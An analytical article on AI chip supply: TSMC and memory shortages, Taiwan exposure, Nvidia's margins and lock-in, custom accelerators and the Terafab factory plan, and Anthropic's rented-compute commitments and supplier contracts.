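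TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target. It is making an exception for 3nm, with new factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and is converting some 5nm equipment in the meantime. According to 张, the first of the new factories should start production in the first half of 2027. TSMC also raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from $52 billion to $56 billion in January. Wei said part of the increase was due to higher equipment prices, so not all of it will add capacity.

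Memory has remained scarce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. In early 2024 high-bandwidth memory made up roughly half of what an accelerator's parts cost, and by late 2025 its share had grown to about two-thirds. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the ASML machines to equip them.

The shortage has been more profitable for memory makers than for TSMC. Wei complained, half joking, that a memory company had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 86 per cent, while TSMC's was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter. This is a little surprising, because three companies make HBM and TSMC has almost no competition. Wei said TSMC avoids sudden large price increases because they would drive customers out of business and it wants customers to trust it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*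 (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said TSMC had become more open about its bargaining power, so this restraint may not last.

Some of the other shortages involved much less advanced products. TSMC didn't have enough test machines, and it reported a shortage of power-management chips, which data centres need in large numbers. Foundries make those chips with decades-old technology. Most other chips made with technology that old were in adequate supply.

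TSMC's own statements make it less clear whether equipment limited its expansion. In June, Wei said TSMC was short of machines for making advanced chips, and that the machines' makers blamed their own suppliers (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, TSMC's finance chief said the company foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion plans. Both statements can be true if TSMC reserved its machines early and the shortage mainly affects what it could build beyond those plans. In October, TSMC again described equipment supply as tight. ASML's order book supports this, so EUV machines may be turning from a chokepoint into a bottleneck as well.

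The chip shortage may be smaller than it appears, because customers competing for the same future business may each order enough chips to win it. Wei said that each customer's forecast was probably honest but that the total was wrong. TSMC therefore discounts the forecasts and sends people to check whether data centres are being built and have power. It still concludes that demand exceeds supply. TSMC has good reason to judge demand correctly, since overestimating it would leave the company with empty factories.

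### If Taiwan stopped exporting

TSMC's most advanced factories and its CoWoS packaging are mostly in Taiwan. HBM is less exposed to a disruption there, because SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea. But without processors and packaging from Taiwan, there would be no accelerators to put it in.

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. It could stop chip production without damaging a factory by cutting off imports, because Taiwan imports more than 90 per cent of its energy and TSMC depends on foreign materials and spare parts. Earthquakes are a more frequent danger but have done limited harm so far. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had most of its equipment running again within a day.

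The supply of new accelerators would soon run out. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held finished goods that had cost $8.8 billion to make. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs make up 70 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's inventory, and that Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on accelerator components in the last quarter of 2025. On those figures, the finished GPUs amounted to about six weeks of production. Some were older H200s that Nvidia probably intended for China. Unfinished accelerators wouldn't help much, since many would be in Taiwan.

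### Arizona, Samsung and Intel

TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4nm chips since late 2024, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B300. The Blackwell wafers had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging because TSMC had no packaging plant in the United States. A second Arizona factory should begin making 3nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to 张.

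In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The new money is for packaging plants and more logic factories at 2nm and below. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave no firm schedule. Roadshowing, a website that summarises investor calls, lists two advanced packaging plants that TSMC plans in Arizona and another that a partner is already building. TSMC is also considering Texas.

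Samsung is the only company that makes advanced logic and HBM and can also package them together. In 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla at a new factory in Texas. It has struggled to get yields high enough to attract the largest customers. According to Wang, Wei said that Samsung hopes to catch up with TSMC within ten years, and that it had set the same goal twenty years ago.

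Intel has advanced factories in Arizona and Oregon and support from the US government. For now, its packaging looks more useful to accelerator designers than its manufacturing of logic chips. Intel's packaging method, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges in the base of the package instead of a large interposer underneath them all. Analysts on TSMC's July call said that a newer version, EMIB-T, was gaining customers. Wei welcomed this, because a customer that gets packaging from Intel can buy more wafers from TSMC. Wider use of EMIB-T would relieve the packaging shortage but would not reduce dependence on TSMC's wafers. Intel remains a large TSMC customer, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June 2026 that it would keep using TSMC to make advanced chips.

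Optimists can point to developments that would have looked unlikely a few years ago. An American factory already makes processors for leading accelerators, TSMC has moved up the schedule for its next one, and customers who can't get enough chips from TSMC have a strong reason to spend money on Samsung and Intel. A long shortage is probably the best chance either company will get, since customers that would normally insist on TSMC may accept a worse yield if the alternative is no chips.

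The pessimistic case is that TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. Of the nearly 20 factories it is building or plans to build in the next few years, 13 are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad, though factories differ in size. TSMC also introduces its newest technology in Taiwan first. It began mass-producing 3nm chips there at the end of 2022, nearly five years before the date planned for Arizona. Factories abroad cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years. A factory in Arizona also protects customers against a blockade of Taiwan but not against a problem with TSMC itself.

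The pessimistic case seems stronger for the rest of this decade. If Taiwan stopped exporting in 2027, TSMC's Arizona plants could keep making some processors as long as they could get materials and support from outside Taiwan, but most of those processors would have no packaging line designed for them. Moving them to Intel's EMIB would require a new package design and a lot of testing. Until packaging plants in Arizona are working at scale, the United States could produce fewer accelerators without Taiwan than TSMC's Arizona wafer output suggests.

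## Developers that design their own chips or plan their own factory

Google and Amazon, two of the four companies that use most of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, design accelerators mainly for their own data centres so that they can buy fewer from Nvidia. OpenAI has begun to do the same with its first chip. SpaceX and Tesla want to go much further and build a chip factory in Texas. Economists call it vertical integration when a company takes over work that it used to pay a supplier for.

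A developer that takes over a step in chip production no longer depends on its old supplier for that step, but it now has to buy whatever that supplier bought. A developer that designs its own accelerator needs a foundry to make it, and one that builds its own foundry needs lithography machines. The developer may also need help from a company it never had to deal with before.

### What ties developers to Nvidia

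Nvidia sold about two-thirds of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100 chips, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Google and Amazon kept most of theirs to use or rent out. Western developers that wanted to buy AI chips outright had to choose mainly between Nvidia and AMD, and Nvidia shipped 93 per cent of those two companies' combined computing power.

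Nvidia charges accordingly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, with a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If m is the gross margin, then

price = production cost ÷ (1 − m)

so Nvidia's customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent in the next quarter, which would bring the multiple down to about 3.5.

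Nvidia's software, as well as its prices, makes the company hard to leave. Its engineers have spent nearly twenty years on CUDA, the software that lets programmers run general calculations on its GPUs, and on libraries of routines tuned for each new chip. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that can in principle run on other hardware, but it gets much of its speed on Nvidia GPUs from those tuned routines. In November 2026 Nvidia also announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The purchase would give Nvidia influence over another tool that developers use every day.

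A developer that stops buying from Nvidia needs a different network as well as a different chip, because Nvidia sells both. Its NVLink connections join the 72 GPUs in a cabinet so closely that a program can treat them almost as one large chip. Networking brought in 18 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Moving a large model to other hardware takes several steps. Engineers first get the model to run, replacing any operations that the new chip's software lacks. They rewrite the few routines that take up most of the running time, such as matrix multiplication and attention (the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others). Then they divide the work among the chips again, because the best division depends on how the network connects them. Finally, they check that training behaves the same way, since small differences in rounding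 can build up over a long run, and after that they have two versions to maintain.

There is no good public figure for the cost of moving to new chips, but a made-up example gives the scale. If the move took 200 engineers a year, at $1 million each, it would cost $200 million. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing would recover that in a year if the new chips cut its spending by 2 per cent. A start-up that spends $50 million a year would have to save its entire computing budget for four years to recover the same amount. For a frontier developer, the delay probably matters more than the money, because the same engineers could have been working on the next model.

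Long contracts slow the move further. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the chips it adds in one year stay in its fleet for several more.

A developer can still benefit from an alternative to Nvidia's chips without switching to it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argued in November 2025 that Google's TPUs were cheap enough for their performance that customers who adopted them would gain even before using one, because Nvidia would have to offer them better terms. Nvidia's margin a year later suggests that it hasn't had to make large concessions.

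### How far Google has got

Google is the most integrated of the frontier developers. It designs TPUs, owns the data centres they run in, trains its models on them and sells the results to very many users. Its capital spending rose from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 billion and $93 billion in 2025, and it could pay for most of that with profits from advertising and its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise most of the money for such spending from outside sources.

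At the end of 2025, Google had computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, with TPUs supplying about 4 million of that, according to longform.social. Microsoft ranked second with just under 3.5 million and relied mostly on Nvidia.

Google still relies on other companies to finish designing its TPUs and to make them. Its engineers decide on the architecture, meaning what units the chip contains and how they work together. Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, which turns that architecture into a layout that a foundry can print. Broadcom also orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished TPUs to Google.

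Epoch AI estimates that the seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to produce and that Google pays about $12,000 for it, with a plausible range of $9,800 to $14,700. Nvidia's B200, which has about the same peak 8-bit arithmetic performance, costs around $6,400 to make and sells for $25,000 to $40,000. Google therefore pays between a third and a half as much for a comparable chip. These prices leave out networking and the salaries of Google's own designers, so the real saving is somewhat smaller.

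The TPU price is uncertain, because neither Google nor Broadcom publishes it. The researchers added up the likely cost of the parts and applied a gross margin of about 60 per cent, based on analysts' estimates and hints from Broadcom's executives. Two outside estimates of the price, $12,000 and $13,000, agree with theirs, but another research firm put it at only $8,000. Google would pay less than Nvidia's customers at any of these prices.

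At a 60 per cent margin, the price is 2.5 times the production cost, so Google pays a smaller markup than the fourfold one Nvidia charges. In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed that it would develop and supply TPUs for Google through 2031, as Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports. The agreement also covers networking parts for Google's future AI racks, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*.

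Google has reportedly given some TPU design work to MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. A second design partner should help Google bargain with Broadcom and would limit the disruption if Broadcom failed. But TSMC makes MediaTek's most advanced chips, so the arrangement doesn't reduce Google's dependence on TSMC.

Google depends on TSMC and the memory makers as much as Nvidia does, and designing a different processor doesn't increase the supply of wafers, packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Designing its own chips may even put a developer further back in the queue for them. Google and Broadcom have to compete for the same factories with Nvidia, whose supply commitments (its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity) rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026.

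By a rough estimate, Google's TPUs have kept pace with a fast-growing market but haven't yet taken much of it from other chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power of the quarter before. Epoch AI also finds that the world's new AI computing power has been doubling every nine months. If it kept doing so between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the total added that quarter was equal to about 9 million H100s, and TPUs made up about 22 per cent of it, almost exactly Google's share in late 2025.

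Google still buys from Nvidia, partly because many of its cloud customers want Nvidia's chips and software. It was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. If Nvidia stopped supplying it, Google would lose some cloud revenue but could keep training its own models on TPUs. If TSMC stopped making chips, Google would get almost no new accelerators of any kind.

### Amazon, OpenAI and Meta

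Amazon does more of the design itself. It bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in 2015, and that team designs Amazon's Trainium chips with support from Marvell and Alchip. Both firms reportedly earn much less from this work than Broadcom earns from TPUs. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Matching the performance of one Nvidia H100 takes roughly one and a half Trainium2s, which cost Amazon about $6,000, while Nvidia sold the H100 for more than $20,000.

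Cheap chips are useful only if somebody wants to use them. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place and that customers had taken all of them. About a million were probably in two large data-centre projects for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, and SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic as the only large outside user. Amazon's chip programme has therefore made it less dependent on Nvidia and more dependent on one customer. (Before Amazon published its figure, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million chips, which is a warning about how far off such estimates can be.)

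OpenAI is working with Broadcom on its own chips, as Google did. On its June 2026 earnings call, Broadcom said it had delivered the first silicon and expected production late in the year, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By September it had started shipping OpenAI's first-generation chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The two companies have a firm contract to install 1.3 gigawatts of chips in 2027, out of a planned 10 gigawatts by 2029. Such orders are commonly measured in power, and 1.3 gigawatts probably means at least several hundred thousand chips. For now, nearly all of OpenAI's work runs on hardware that other companies designed.

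| Company | Chip | Outside design help | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Broadcom, reportedly MediaTek | Eighth-generation TPU 8i in production; about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter |
| Amazon | Trainium | Marvell, Alchip | Trainium3 on offer to customers since December 2025, after 1.4 million Trainium2 |
| OpenAI | First own chip | Broadcom | First shipments by September; 1.3 GW due in 2027 |
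| Meta | MTIA | Broadcom | First 1 GW of a 3 GW plan due from the second half of 2027 |

Three of the four companies in the table rely on Broadcom. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* puts Broadcom's forecast for AI chip revenue at $21.7 billion for a single quarter, more than it earned from AI chips in all of 2025. Developers that wanted to depend less on Nvidia have thus made Broadcom very important. This is less risky than depending on Nvidia, since Marvell, Alchip and MediaTek offer similar services and the customer keeps its own architecture. But a new partner would probably need two years or more to bring out such a chip, and a developer that lost Broadcom would buy from Nvidia again in the meantime.

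### Terafab

SpaceX and Tesla also want to manufacture their own chips. In August 2026 they formally unveiled the first phase of Terafab, a chip factory on land that SpaceX owns in Grimes County, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that this phase should cost $16.8 billion and that the finished site would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. The companies plan to make, package and test logic and memory chips there.

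Elon Musk, who runs both companies, wants Terafab eventually to produce one terawatt of computing power a year, measured by the electricity the chips would draw. This target is better read as an ambition than as a production plan. All the AI chips sold up to the start of 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so Terafab would have to make about a hundred times that amount every year. If the computing power produced worldwide kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take five years to grow a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise in electricity use would take longer, because newer chips are more efficient.

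SpaceX and Tesla have said they intend Terafab to make processors for Tesla's humanoid robots and driverless cars, and high-power processors for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit. The robot and car processors would run models that have already been trained. Even if Terafab succeeds, SpaceX's AI laboratory will probably keep training its models on Nvidia GPUs for some years.

#### Who would supply it

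Intel would supply the process technology, the detailed recipe for making the chips. Intel's chief executive confirmed in October that Terafab would license Intel's 14A process and that Musk's team would build and run the factory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) ("Intel and Elon Musk are building a joint Terafab"). The article also says the project has begun ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. The last three sell equipment for steps such as etching, coating and inspection. Terafab would need ASML, as TSMC does, and would join the queue behind much larger customers.

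Nobody has publicly agreed to supply the memory technology. *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by early October the companies had named only Intel as a partner, apart from TSMC, which was only in talks. Intel doesn't sell HBM. Even Samsung was slow to get its twelve-layer HBM approved, and a company that has never made memory would have to license the technology from one of its future competitors or buy the memory from them, as everyone else does.

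Intel's process is also risky. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel found its first external customer for 18A, the generation before 14A, only in November 2026. A licence also can't transfer everything that makes a factory work. Even within Intel, small differences between factories lowered the yield, so since the 1990s the company has made new factories copy the original's machines and settings in minute detail. Terafab's builders are trying to acquire some of that knowledge by hiring. *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) describes one recruit, Gary Jiang, who had run Intel factories in Arizona.

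TSMC might also take part. It won't license its technology, but HardverFokusz.hu reports that it might help to build and maintain the plant and rent some of the space in return. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Musk denied rumours that TSMC would take over the project and described the idea as something like a sublease of a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made. Such a deal would make the project much more likely to produce good chips, though some of the chips made in Musk's factory would be TSMC's.

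#### The schedule

Musk said on a call on 20 October 2026 that the target for Terafab was volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and said he put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

TSMC's first Arizona factory is the best comparison. TSMC announced it in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years later. It had trouble finding enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Terafab would have about two years from its formal unveiling to start production. If it took as long as the Arizona plant, production would begin in early 2031.

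The comparison is generous to Terafab in some ways. TSMC had built many factories before, and it brought to Arizona a process that already worked in Taiwan. Musk's companies have never built a chip factory, and Intel hasn't yet used 14A in mass production. But TSMC was in no great hurry in Arizona, while Musk's companies often build very fast. SpaceX has also brought difficult manufacturing in-house, including most of its rocket engines and many of its satellite parts. That record is a reason to think Terafab could beat TSMC's time, but it gives little reason to believe the 2028 date, because even an excellent builder has to wait for ASML's machines and then find out why the first wafers fail.

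### Which steps are worth owning

The potential savings are much larger at some stages of the supply chain than at others. Nvidia's recent margin, combined with Epoch AI's estimates of what the four largest chip designers spent on components in 2025, shows roughly where $100 spent on an Nvidia accelerator goes.

| Recipient | Share of $100 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross profit | $75 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $15 |
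| Advanced packaging | $4 |
| Logic wafers | $3 |
| Other parts | $3 |

These figures combine two years and exclude the servers that Nvidia sells with some of its chips, but the differences are too large for that to matter. A developer that designs its own chip and pays Broadcom's margin spends about $63 on the same components, so it saves $37 before paying its own designers. TSMC's gross margin was about two-thirds in mid-2026, so a developer that also made the logic wafers as cheaply as TSMC does would save only about another $2 in production cost. The saving would be bigger if Broadcom's markup fell along with the wafer cost, but the wafers would still be a small part of the total.

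A factory could save a lot of money by making memory, which accounts for a larger share of the cost than logic and earns its makers high margins. But Terafab, which has a process and a partner for logic, has named neither for memory.

Low wafer costs also mean that Terafab could have a low yield and still make a chip much cheaper than Nvidia's. If its yield were half of TSMC's, each good processor would need twice as many wafers, which would add about $3 on the scale above. But the factory would also produce only half as many good chips from the same number of wafers, and Musk's main reason for building it is to get more chips.

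#### Security of supply

The case for a factory rests more on secure supply than on cost. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes the factory's purpose as securing computing power for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. A factory in Texas could keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, and its owner wouldn't have to outbid Apple and Nvidia for wafers. A shortage costs a developer far more than the price of the missing wafers, so an owner could reasonably accept a worse and more expensive process as insurance.

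But logic chips made in Texas are no use without memory chips, and a factory can't run for long without spare parts from the Netherlands and Japan. If every step is on one site, a single fire or power failure could also stop them all.

Owning the design gives a developer a more modest kind of security, because it can decide what to make from the wafers it gets, though it doesn't get extra ones. Google orders some TPUs with a lot of memory for training and cheaper ones for running finished models, whereas Nvidia has to design for many customers at once. Epoch AI estimates that the sixth-generation TPU for inference costs about $4,100 and the larger seventh-generation one about $12,000, so using the expensive chip for everything would waste a lot of money.

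Chip designers have to guess what models will need two or three years ahead, and a chip that closely fits current models may not suit later ones. Google is better placed than most to guess, because its model builders and chip designers can talk to each other while both designs are still changing. It can also use Nvidia's chips instead if it guesses wrong.

#### Scale, experience and the risk of an empty factory

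Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company orders ten thousand or a million. Suppose a programme costs $2 billion per generation, including software, and saves $13,000 per chip, the smallest gap between the B200 and TPU prices given above. The programme breaks even at about 154,000 chips. Google passes that number in weeks, and OpenAI's order for 2027 is probably large enough too. A developer that needs 50,000 accelerators would spend less by buying them from another company.

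The same logic applies much more strongly to a factory. If the first phase of Terafab lasts five years before its equipment needs replacing, it costs about $3.4 billion a year whether or not it makes any chips. TSMC can fill an idle production line with orders from phone makers or other designers, and it learns from all their products. Terafab would supply only Musk's companies, so a year of weak robot sales or a failed model would leave expensive machines idle when their owner could least afford it.

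Musk answers that his companies will need more chips than the whole industry now makes. If he is right, utilisation won't be a problem, and renting space to TSMC would cover part of the risk if he is wrong. The first phase would cost not much more than a quarter of what TSMC is investing in 2026, which limits both the possible loss and what the factory could make. Zafar reported an earlier estimate of $55 billion for the project.

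Experienced companies misjudge demand in both directions, as Intel recently did. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. A cautious manufacturer can leave its customers short of chips, which supports Musk's wish not to rely on outside manufacturers. But a newcomer isn't likely to predict how many factories it needs any better than Intel did.

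On balance, designing a chip is worthwhile for a developer that needs a few hundred thousand accelerators and can keep its programmers working on two kinds of hardware. Building a factory looks like a poor investment for any developer this decade, unless it expects to lose access to TSMC altogether. A developer can get more supply more cheaply by paying a memory maker to add a production line in return for some of the output, or by having a second foundry make its chip. In October, HardverFokusz.hu ran a headline about Anthropic turning to a 2nm Samsung chip. If Samsung's yields are good enough, a Samsung-made chip would reduce a developer's dependence on TSMC without the developer having to learn to run a factory.

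## Rented computing power and borrowed money

A developer can also rent accelerators instead of designing or buying them. Anthropic gets nearly all its computing power this way, and many of the terms are now public. It published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public for the first time, and amended it three times in November. US law requires such a document to describe a company's finances, main contracts and risks.

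In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, Forlini reported. That is 48 cents per dollar of revenue, much less than in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but computing spending rose faster, to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar.

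Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It attributed much of the change to $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term commitments, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Such capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Half of the quarter's bill went on machines that Anthropic hadn't reserved well in advance. Charges of $2.0 billion for a donation-matching programme also contributed to the loss.

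### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Multi-year contracts are cheaper partly because the buyer takes on more of the risk. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion even if it leaves the machines idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its contract with SpaceX sets a maximum instead of a minimum.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
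|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |

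With Google and Amazon, Anthropic has to make up any shortfall at the end. Apart from some adjustments and exceptions,

total payment = max(minimum, value of the computing power used)

The press gave very different totals for everything Anthropic owes, mostly because reporters counted different things.

| Total | Filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | 26 October | Contracts with computing suppliers that start in 2026 and 2027 |
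| $542–567 billion | 26 October | The same, plus an estimate for TPU capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| up to $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud contracts plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed by 30 September or since |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

The two November totals are the most complete, but they leave out the estimated TPU payments, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts at $150 billion to $175 billion. Adding these payments brings the sum to more than $1 trillion.

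Anthropic can't have signed all $417 billion of the contracts on 31 December 2025, the date Forlini gives. Sean dates the Google contract to March 2026 and Amazon's to April, and the SpaceX agreements date from May onwards. The contracts with those three companies came to $345 billion at the October figures. Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December, so the filing most likely lists contracts signed after that date.

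Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of the total in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. For computing to take the same share of revenue as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $146 billion over those twelve months. (This is only a rough guide, because payments and accounting costs don't fall in exactly the same periods.)

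Anthropic has enough money for now. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In November it raised another $91.6 billion from the public and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to suppliers, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the initial rate. But the filing projects $451.6 billion of payments before the end of 2030, with the average rising to about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months.

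Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. In June, they had committed to about $10.8 billion in contracts. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he expects growth to exceed about nine times in ten.

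Anthropic could avoid some of the payments. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that depend on the supplier getting funding, a building or a permit. But only $4.3 billion of that was due in the first year, so cancelling would save little if demand fell soon.

### Supplier, investor, customer and rival

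Three cloud companies are each a supplier, investor, customer and rival of Anthropic. Google has the largest contract of the three. It held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in June, according to Fortune (2026), and its Gemini models compete directly with Claude.

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic more money on conditions tied to its growth, so the money is easiest to get when the company is doing well. Google will provide up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their contracts.

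Google's shareholding in Anthropic gives Anthropic little protection in a shortage of computing power, so its main protection is its contract. Suppose Google can rent a block of accelerators to Anthropic for $1 million, and either company could use it to earn $2 million from customers, which is roughly the ratio Anthropic achieved in the second quarter. If Google keeps the block, it takes in $2 million. If it rents the block out, it receives $1 million in rent plus a 14 per cent interest in Anthropic's $1 million gain, or $1.14 million. The stake therefore adds only $140,000 to the value of renting. The example assumes that Google could find the extra customers, which it might not.

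Besides the risk that these suppliers will put their own needs first, Anthropic warned investors that the suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use what they learn to compete with it. A cloud company knows how many accelerators a customer has reserved and when it wants them, which could reveal a lot about the customer's next model.

The suppliers' shares don't give them control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners". Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC bought $26.0 billion of it in November. Amazon's stake is limited to 12 per cent and Google's to 14.99 per cent, although each company can waive its own limit.

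### SpaceX's 90-day clause

SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Willison (2026) pointed out that, according to the filing, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The agreements would be worth about $45 billion if they ran their full term, but they committed the two companies for only a few months.

Musk said the short term was SpaceX's request. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that when the US securities regulator asked why SpaceX hadn't filed the agreements themselves, SpaceX's lawyers replied that the company could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because computing power was so scarce. The same scarcity would make it hard for Anthropic to replace SpaceX. A clause that gives both sides the same right can therefore favour the seller in a shortage and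 the buyer in a glut.

Later contracts kept the clause but delayed when it could be used. By June, according to SpaceX's final prospectus, neither side could give notice during the first three months. The companies then expanded the deal several times. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus put it at up to $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised by 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍* ("Scale of Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX revealed"). By late October it had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. The monthly fee would be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, and Anthropic expected that delivery to be complete in December.

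Under the October terms, neither side can give notice to cancel the first agreement before January 2027 or the second before March. If either side gave notice as soon as it could, the first agreement would end in about early April and the second at the end of May. The larger deal is therefore safer than the original one for a few months, but after that Anthropic could lose much more computing power at equally short notice.

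SpaceX received 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power in the same quarter. Neither company has publicly connected the two figures, but if they describe the same payments, SpaceX received half of Anthropic's computing budget that quarter.

### What several suppliers protect against

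Spreading work over four companies' accelerators and several clouds protects Anthropic against problems with any one supplier, such as a late chip, a failed data centre or a demand for a higher price.

The protection depends on how evenly Anthropic spreads the work. Averaged over their terms, the minimum payments are about $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11.0 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft. SpaceX's full monthly fee comes to about $37 billion a year. On the concentration index used earlier for market shares, these four score about 3,570, the same as 2.8 suppliers of equal size. SpaceX is the largest supplier by payments and can also leave most easily. These figures overstate its share of the computing power, because short-term capacity costs more, and they leave out Anthropic's smaller suppliers.

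A developer can move work only if another cloud has room. When one cloud cuts a customer's allocation because of a general shortage, the others are probably full too. A new customer then has to pay high short-term prices, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

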